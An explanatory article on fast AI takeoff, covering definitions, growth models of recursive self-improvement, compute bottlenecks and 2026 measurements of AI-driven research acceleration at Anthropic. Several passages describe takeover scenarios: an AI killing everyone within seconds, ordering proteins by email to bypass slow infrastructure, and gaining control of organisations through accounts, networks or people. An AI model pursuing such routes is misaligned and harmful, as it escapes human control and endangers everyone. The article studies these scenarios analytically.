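# Fast AI Takeoff and the Speed of Change in Food, Shelter and Security

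## What a fast takeoff is

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it is too short for governments, companies and other institutions to adapt while it is happening. Depending on the author, that means anything from minutes to about a year. The idea comes from an argument about machines that design machines. A large enough change in AI could also affect the power supply, food shops and the police, though not necessarily as quickly as the AI itself improved. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these two speeds.

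### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good set out the original version at Oxford in the 1960s. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same, until human intelligence was far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

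Good's argument doesn't imply any particular timescale. A machine that designs better than any engineer might still need ten years to produce the next model, and each model might improve on the last by less. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on growth equations that the argument doesn't specify. The argument also covers only design. A designer needs compute, the computing power used to train AI, run it and experiment on it, and somebody has to manufacture the chips. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and none did. His missed prediction doesn't weaken the argument's logic, but it is a reason to distrust dates that rest on that logic alone.

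Later writers usually place the start of the loop earlier than Good did. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, with or without human help. It can begin once a machine is useful in an AI laboratory, even if that machine does not beat everyone at everything.

### Minutes, years and doublings

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. He measures from when a machine roughly matches the intellect of a representative human adult to when one vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, says this division seems in line with common usage.

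Bostrom tied these spans to what people could still do. Over decades, states can negotiate treaties, universities can train new experts, and engineers can build new kinds of secure infrastructure and replace what fails. Over months or a few years, people don't have time to build new systems, but they can apply existing ones to the problem. Over hours, almost everything depends on preparations already in place. On his scale a three-month takeoff is moderate, though more recent authors may call it "fast".

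Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), preferred to measure takeoff speed by economic growth. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a slow one, in which progress accelerates continuously across a large firm or the wider economy. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. AI Impacts gives a similar test, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.

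The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, every takeoff would count as slow, because any four-year period that included a year in which output doubled would also show a doubling.

This slow takeoff would still be quick. World output growing at 3% a year doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If the one-year doubling directly followed the four-year doubling, the world economy would quadruple in five years. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term for this reason. Christiano's "slow" means smooth, and a smooth takeoff could even arrive at an earlier date, because AI would contribute to further AI development throughout.

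Christiano thinks the smooth path is more likely because it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI first, and he expects that version to change the world a great deal. The argument depends most on this last claim, which is wrong if AI just short of some threshold turns out to be nearly useless.

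Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, rejected economic output as a measure of takeoff speed in a 2021 reply to Christiano. He mainly expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until the AI kills everyone within seconds, with no year of spectacular growth beforehand. His scenario is extreme, but it shows that a test based on output would miss a takeoff in which the decisive event comes before the economic boom, or instead of it.

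### From weeks or hours to months

Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended the idea of a sudden takeoff since well before that exchange. According to MIRI, the research institute he helped to found, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated online in late 2008 whether AI systems could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky took seriously a rapid spiral of self-improvement that, in the summary by Haggstrom (2013), would produce an AI able to take over the world within "perhaps weeks or even hours". Hanson also expected upheaval, but from software emulations of human brains. He thought people would learn to make these and copy them cheaply, which would quickly transform the labour market and then the economy.

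In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011), Hanson said that their key disagreement was about how local the change would be when it started, not about the rate it might eventually reach. He doubted that one team could find an insight powerful enough to leave every other team behind in a very short time. He argued that innovation usually consists of a few good ideas and a great deal of detail. Locality is still relevant to speed, because if many teams advance together, the rest of the world sees the intermediate stages and has some warning.

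Hanson's example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It improved for a while and then stalled, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had gone on to build Cyc, a system full of hand-collected knowledge, which had not taken off after fifteen years either. He also thought a small shortfall could hide a large jump, just as dialling nine-tenths of a phone number correctly does not connect you to the person at all. Two old programs that stalled are weak evidence about a system that can do research well, and the phone-number comparison assumes the sharp threshold that was in dispute.

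By 2018 Christiano had become the main defender of gradual change. Hanson's scenario looked less relevant than it had in 2008 because, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation. Although Christiano is the leading sceptic of a fast takeoff, the same essay puts his probability of one at about one in three.

The overnight version has since lost ground. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from an organisation that gives career advice, the judgement is that few people now find it plausible, because experiments and training runs still take time. A jump over some months remains possible in that account. The article sorts current opinion into two camps:

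- One camp expects steady progress and then an intelligence explosion that lasts 3 to 12 months, with better algorithms as the main driver. An accelerating industrial explosion follows, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.
- The other expects the changes in intelligence, technology and industry to gather speed together over 5 to 20 years, mainly through more chips and more robots.

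The 3 to 12 months cover only the improvement of the AI, while the 5 to 20 years also include factories and the wider economy, so the camps' views are somewhat closer than they appear. The remark about overnight jumps is one organisation's interpretation of the field and is not based on a poll. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, still describes a fast takeoff as lasting perhaps days or even hours.

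A takeoff lasting months would be fast enough to cause most of the difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, warns of decisions that would have to be made much faster than human institutions normally work, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

### Capability speed and impact speed

The definitions so far measure two different speeds. Bostrom's measures capability speed, or how fast AI systems improve. Christiano's measures something closer to impact speed, or how fast the world outside the laboratory changes, as does AI Impacts' description of takeoff as a passage from small to overwhelming influence in the world. These speeds can differ. An AI could become superhuman in a week, but a lack of factories could delay its effects by ten years. Conversely, Hanson's brain emulations could upend an economy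 without being cleverer than the people they copy.

Vaccines show why a jump in capability need not bring a jump in impact. Yudkowsky observes that designing one can take a day and that the rest is "bureaucratic time". If trials, approval and manufacture take 300 days, a designer a thousand times faster cuts the total from 301 days to just over 300. "Bureaucratic" is also a loaded word for this delay. A regulator can shorten the approval queue by working weekends, but trials have to wait for immune systems to respond, and someone has to build a plant to make the doses.

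At the 2011 debate, an audience member objected that however fast a machine thinks, it must deal with stock exchanges at the speed of the exchanges, and if it wants tanks it needs mines and factories. Yudkowsky replied that an observer at the dawn of human intelligence might have said brains would change little, since they had no control over the cell's machinery for making proteins. Yet people went on to build their own factories far faster than evolution had built that machinery. He added that an AI that understood how proteins fold could email a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and have the protein back in 72 hours.

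The reply shows that slow infrastructure can sometimes be bypassed, but not that bypassing it is quick. Human factories developed quickly only compared with natural selection. Three days is the time it takes to have a protein delivered, and several unsolved steps remain between a protein and anything like an economy. Yudkowsky and Hanson did not settle how long those steps would take.

Impact speed depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, public bodies and households. A better AI model changes a hospital only after someone has bought it, connected it to the records and persuaded the staff to rely on it. 80,000 Hours argues that AI workers could diffuse far faster than earlier technologies because they could step into existing jobs. This argument is reasonable for work done on a computer, but weaker for physical work such as laying pipe.

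### The steps between a laboratory and a household

A takeoff changes daily life only if several events happen in order. The AI improves and gains access to systems outside the laboratory, perhaps through an account, a network connection, a robot or a person willing to follow its instructions. It acts through that access, and the action changes a service people need, such as electricity or food delivery. People then disconnect something, switch to a backup or make repairs, or they fail to do so.

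Each step has its own duration, but people arguing about takeoff often try to estimate only the first. If the steps happen one after another, the slowest limits the overall speed. But they can overlap. An agent, in the AI industry's sense, is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, so a company that deploys one has already granted it some access. If the system behind the agent later improves sharply, the second step has already happened. Access can also make up for limited ability. A mediocre system that controls a pumping station could do more harm in an hour than a superb one with no connection to anything, which is why published takeover scenarios depend so heavily on what the AI can reach. The response may also come early enough to stop the sequence before anyone loses food, shelter or security.

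The effect on food, shelter and security also depends on the kind of change. Each can break down, come under someone else's control, or be rebuilt in a new form.

The systems that provide food and shelter can break quickly because only one essential part has to fail. A power cut stops a shop's refrigerators and card terminals at once, and a block of flats with electric heating begins to cool the same evening. Some effects take longer to appear because people can live for a while on the food they have at home.

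Control of an organisation can change without interrupting its work. The warehouse still ships food, the locks still open and the patrols still go out, but on different orders. Taking over a computer account may take seconds. Keeping control of an organisation takes longer, because employees and soldiers can notice, refuse or leave. How long it takes depends mostly on how much of the work still needs them.

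Rebuilding has so far taken months or years. Crops need a season, concrete has to cure, and recruits need training. Anyone who expects a takeoff to improve housing or food supply within weeks has to explain which of these delays would disappear and what would replace the process that causes it. According to 80,000 Hours, the ultimate limit on the speed of an industrial explosion is how quickly a complete production loop of solar panels, chip factories and robots could be built, and nobody knows how quickly that is.

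## How AI research could speed itself up

Inside an AI company, the loop that Good described for machines in general runs through algorithms. Researchers and their AI assistants look for better algorithms, which might train a model with less computation or get more work out of an existing one. The company can then train a more capable model on the same chips, or run more copies of the old one, and these models help look for the next algorithm.

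Companies already use AI to improve AI, though people still do much of the work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. This gain is far too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but it fed directly back into AI development.

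Each improvement in AI adds research labour, but it also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are usually harder. The mathematics of takeoff is mostly about which of these effects grows faster.

### The growth equation

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models of takeoff build on a formula from the economist Charles Jones. Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

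dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology. In the AI version it is the efficiency of the software, or how much useful work a company gets from a given amount of compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.
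- β (beta) is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

As long as all the researchers are human, L does not depend on A, and percentage growth slows unless the company keeps hiring. Automation changes this. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute they run on, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L and collecting the powers of A gives:

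dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k. Writing r for 1 + λ − β leaves a short equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

When r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before, and the growth rate falls toward zero. When r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. This last case occurs exactly when λ exceeds β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

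The letter r can cause confusion, because other papers use it for λ/β instead of 1 + λ − β. Tom Davidson, who writes on takeoff for Forethought, describes λ/β as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The two expressions exceed 1 in exactly the same cases, so the threshold is the same, but their values differ. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, λ/β is 2 and 1 + λ − β is 1.4.

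Strictly, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. He doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Growth would follow the curve for a while, then reach a limit the equation leaves out, such as the best performance that a given kind of chip or algorithm allows.

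### What different values of r mean in months

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 6 months. If r = 2, each later doubling takes half as long as the last, so the next three take 3 months, 1.5 months and about three weeks. The total time gets ever closer to 12 months, when A becomes infinite. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published the same pattern in 1985, with the first doubling taking two years and A becoming infinite after four years.

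Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, that factor is about 0.87, so the second doubling takes 5.2 months, the third takes 4.5, and A becomes infinite after about 46 months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and A never becomes infinite.

Both r = 2 and r = 1.2 are above the threshold, but ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take just under 12 months at r = 2 and about 35 months at r = 1.2. Evidence that r is greater than 1 is therefore not yet evidence for a fast takeoff. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, since starting from 3 months instead of 6 would halve every duration here.

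### The time each cycle takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain took effect immediately. Ord objects that real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the room. Those steps are too short to hear, and a smooth curve describes them well enough. But in AI research a step may last months or years. Ord calls the length of one full cycle the generation time.

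If no cycle can be shorter than a month, the cycles in the earlier r = 2 example, each yielding one doubling, last 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. Ten doublings now take 17.5 months instead of about 12. The next ten take another ten months, whereas under the smooth equation they all happen in the last nine hours of month 12.

If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by a finite date, however large the gains per cycle, because only a limited number of cycles fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that infinite growth by a finite date requires both that cycle times shrink so fast that their sum is finite and that the gains add up without limit. Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so even enormous gains per cycle would not be enough.

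Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and Ord thinks this kind of explosion is more likely. He expects AI to shorten the cycles until they reach some minimum, after which progress continues at a constant but very high rate and finally levels off. He points out that even a tenfold speed-up that didn't change the shape of the curve would bring a decade of progress every year.

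How short the cycles could get depends on what the AI is changing. An AI could redesign a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. The fastest cycles also change the smallest part of the system. Ord thinks an agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold without changing the underlying model would make some progress and then run out of improvements.

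A takeoff lasting days would therefore require very short training runs. Ten doublings in ten days, at one doubling per cycle, would leave one day per cycle to choose what to try, run the experiments, train the successor and check that it works. Suppose a training run takes 90 days at the outset. To finish one in a day on the same chips, developers would need algorithms 90 times as efficient, and they would have to use the whole gain for speed rather than capability. A 90-fold gain is between six and seven doublings, and in the r = 2 example the first six take nearly 12 months. If training sped up this way, the days-long phase could come only at the end of a takeoff that had already lasted much longer.

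AI progress might depend less on training runs if a single discovery were worth many doublings at once, or if an AI could improve a finished model by adjusting it directly. Someone would still have to test whether the change worked. As with vaccine trials, a brilliant researcher can't shorten the test itself, but can choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that improved by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence affected which hypothesis an agent chose but not how long the test took. An agent that always made the best available choice needed 9.4 units of time when each test took 1 unit, and 902 when each took 100. The gap mostly reflects the hundredfold difference in test time that Luuk built in, so the simulation illustrates how slow tests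 can limit progress but doesn't measure any real delay. Luuk treats purely digital work, which includes much of AI research, as the main exception to this limit.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

These equations don't show whether today's AI systems meet the conditions for acceleration. In September 2026, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues attempted a first answer in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up even when people, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. They stress that automating research is not enough by itself, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the AI improves.

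Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms directly, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder, and they also affect it indirectly, by making the AI researchers more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of discovery by more than 1%, counting both effects. That is the same threshold as r > 1, except that these economists don't assume the elasticities stay constant. They rearrange it into a product that they can partly measure:

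return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have the staff and chips devoted to improving it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many separate tests. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

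There is almost no direct evidence of how much AI capability raises research productivity, so the economists work out how large the effect would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each additional index point must raise research productivity by about 15%. At that rate, the 4.5 points from doubling algorithmic efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

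They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, short of the required 15%, which would have meant about a ninefold gain.

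The result of this calculation depends on uncertain figures. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. The threshold is uncertain too. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted, not just pretraining. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% from the engineers' estimate would exceed. But research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again.

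The latest index points have also probably raised productivity by more than the earlier ones did, a trend the average hides. The economists say their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, so their results are only weak evidence that the threshold hasn't been reached yet. Even after it was crossed, the speed would still be uncertain, as the 46-month example shows.

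This calibration covers only the software loop. AI companies also spend their revenue on more chips and data, which they use to build better AI. Adding this economic loop could make progress accelerate even if software improvements alone would not, but it is slower, especially if it depends on building more robots and factories.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

In a further version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues drop the single index of capability, so an AI can get better at research without getting better at everything else. This version separates narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value elsewhere. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop. An AI could rapidly get better at making training code run faster, and so speed up its own development, while improving only slowly at running a hospital ward.

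The difference is likely because optimising code has a quick, easy test: whether the program runs faster. Many other tasks have no such test, and the data needed to learn them may be scarce. Narrow acceleration would also reach mathematics and much other programming, where checking is similarly easy. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them fast enough, and those improvements might slow as the easily tested tasks run out. The speed of broad improvement matters most for food, shelter and security, but the calibration does not measure it separately.

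The narrow loop could also run for a while and stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the total falls only by half. Further work on that process then gains nothing. Some programs are also close to a limit. A program that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and they could look like the start of an explosion at the time.

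In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns on spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so results might well differ for other kinds of research.

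Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. A system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. That algorithm would help wherever data is scarce, and capabilities that had been improving slowly might then catch up quickly.

### Whether scarce chips stop the loop

So far, more AI researchers have meant more research, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If better software gave a company a million extra automated researchers but no extra chips, many of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, ranks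 this bottleneck among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

The answer depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Cars and drivers are complements, for example, so a taxi firm with 20 cars gains very little from its hundredth driver. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

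The effect on the loop is large. The table below shows the results of the standard formula for a company whose compute stays fixed while its research labour grows. Research output starts at 1, and labour and compute have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
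| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 | unlimited |

If researchers and compute are complements and compute has a weight of one half, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the company's output. If compute had a weight of one tenth, output could rise tenfold. A bottleneck can therefore rule out an explosion and still allow a large one-off speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu show that if labour and compute are substitutes, the loop explodes when λ exceeds β, as before. If they are complements, it explodes only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on. In that case, a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

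They then tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

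Whitfill and Wu also tested the possibility that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the best current models. These models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate changed to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments rises with them.

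So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and neither result is secure. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's later 90% figure suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed the same over the years, but there is no good evidence on whether it did.

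The result in favour of substitutes is also weaker than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the two estimates as qualitatively similar, but only the first is above 1, the threshold between a bottleneck and an explosion. Almost all the data also come from years when people did the research, and AI researchers might be more or less able to replace experiments with thought.

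Davidson's case against the bottleneck is partly about how much AI progress could speed up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after AI takes over AI research while the stock of chips stays constant. They conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has recently been and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. They expect returns to software research to be high enough to keep progress from slowing down straight away. The result depends on those returns, and they don't trust the exact numbers. Still, ten years of progress in one year would be a takeoff lasting months, without any new chips.

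A more direct reply is that clever researchers would need fewer or smaller experiments. They could choose better experiments, or test an idea on a small model and predict its effect on a large one. If a trial at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the compute for one full-size experiment would be enough for a thousand such trials. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility but note that a fixed thousandfold saving makes research faster without changing the condition for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials.

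It is unclear how much small trials can achieve, because some algorithms work well only at large scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the stock of chips were fixed, progress might therefore stall because the best new ideas needed bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the difference arose instead because companies expected to have more chips every year, which gave them good reason to look for algorithms that suited large runs. Under a long shortage, they might look for ones that suited small runs, as university laboratories already do.

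One weakness of the complements argument is that it takes the current mix of staff and chips as its baseline. If the baseline were instead a company with today's chips and one slow researcher, the same formula would predict that a thousand capable colleagues would barely improve its output, which is hard to believe. How much extra labour can raise output before chips become the limit depends on how short of labour companies already are, and they have been adding chips quickly enough for that shortage to be real. The chip bottleneck looks more likely to limit how far a software explosion goes than to prevent an early speed-up, but no experiment has tested this directly.

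### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the argument at an earlier point. He considers the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and argues that it rests on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported, including David Chalmers (2010) and Bostrom (2014) in the best-known philosophical defences.

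Chalmers's argument relies on such an assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. As *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) summarises it, a chain of ever better AI designers like Good's leads to superintelligence only if each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives a simple case where this fails. If every generation improves by half as much as the one before, an AI can keep improving itself for ever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

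Walsh's example also fails Ord's condition that the gains add up without limit, so it would fail even with shorter cycles. But shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for example, have a total that eventually passes any number. A sceptic therefore has to show that returns diminish quickly enough for the total to have a limit, not just that they diminish.

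Evidence from other fields suggests that the returns to research diminish quickly. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in which research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. If AI research follows the same pattern, each new generation of AI researchers will face a harder task than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025) give the best answer in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, although they did not write it as a reply to Thorstad. They accept that returns diminish but argue, from empirical evidence, that feedback could overcome this once AI automates AI research. Unlike discoveries in most industries, better AI software would increase the supply of automated researchers, so progress can accelerate even while each of them achieves less. In Jones's equation, Bloom's finding is a reason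 to think β is large, but the outcome still depends on whether λ is larger.

This answer makes an explosion possible but doesn't show that one is likely. According to Whitfill and Wu, earlier estimates of whether λ exceeds β are imperfect and vary by field, and a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts AI below the threshold so far. The claim Thorstad disputes, that AI would become orders of magnitude more intelligent, also requires more than acceleration. Returns would have to hold up over many doublings, which a few good years of data can't establish. Ord adds that a process that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after might still never approach infinity. When r is close to 1, a difference too small to measure determines whether growth speeds up or dies away.

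## What the measurements show and how far ahead anyone can forecast

Earlier estimates relied on public data and on guesses about how AI companies use their chips. In autumn 2026, better evidence came from inside two of those companies. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI published its own figures, which suggest a much smaller speed-up.

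### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

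Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for scatter in the scores but not for doubts about what the index measures.

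The newest models account for part of the result. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it reported a speed-up of about 1.7. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose to 1.9 once METR added models that Anthropic was using internally but had not released. He thinks that with the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

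METR's estimate also depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small AI news blog, other reasonable methods gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were unusually low, so some of its later gain was catching up. Catching up is easier than leading because other companies have already shown what is possible, and that advantage ends when the company reaches the front. Another explanation is that rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

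METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the speed-up began, and that AI's share has grown since.

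People still run the research. Anthropic staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's own index, in which Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction, with a person overseeing. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

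### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

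The redactions make the study hard to evaluate. Readers can examine the index scores, but METR relied more on other evidence, so a flaw in the scores wouldn't refute the conclusion. Readers also can't tell how strong the redacted evidence is. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its staff still disagreed after seeing it.

The index consists of well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may have improved less at messier work. But the index can also miss real gains. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics had not accelerated much, even though AI systems had begun to solve famous open problems.

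Staff estimates of their own productivity are even weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

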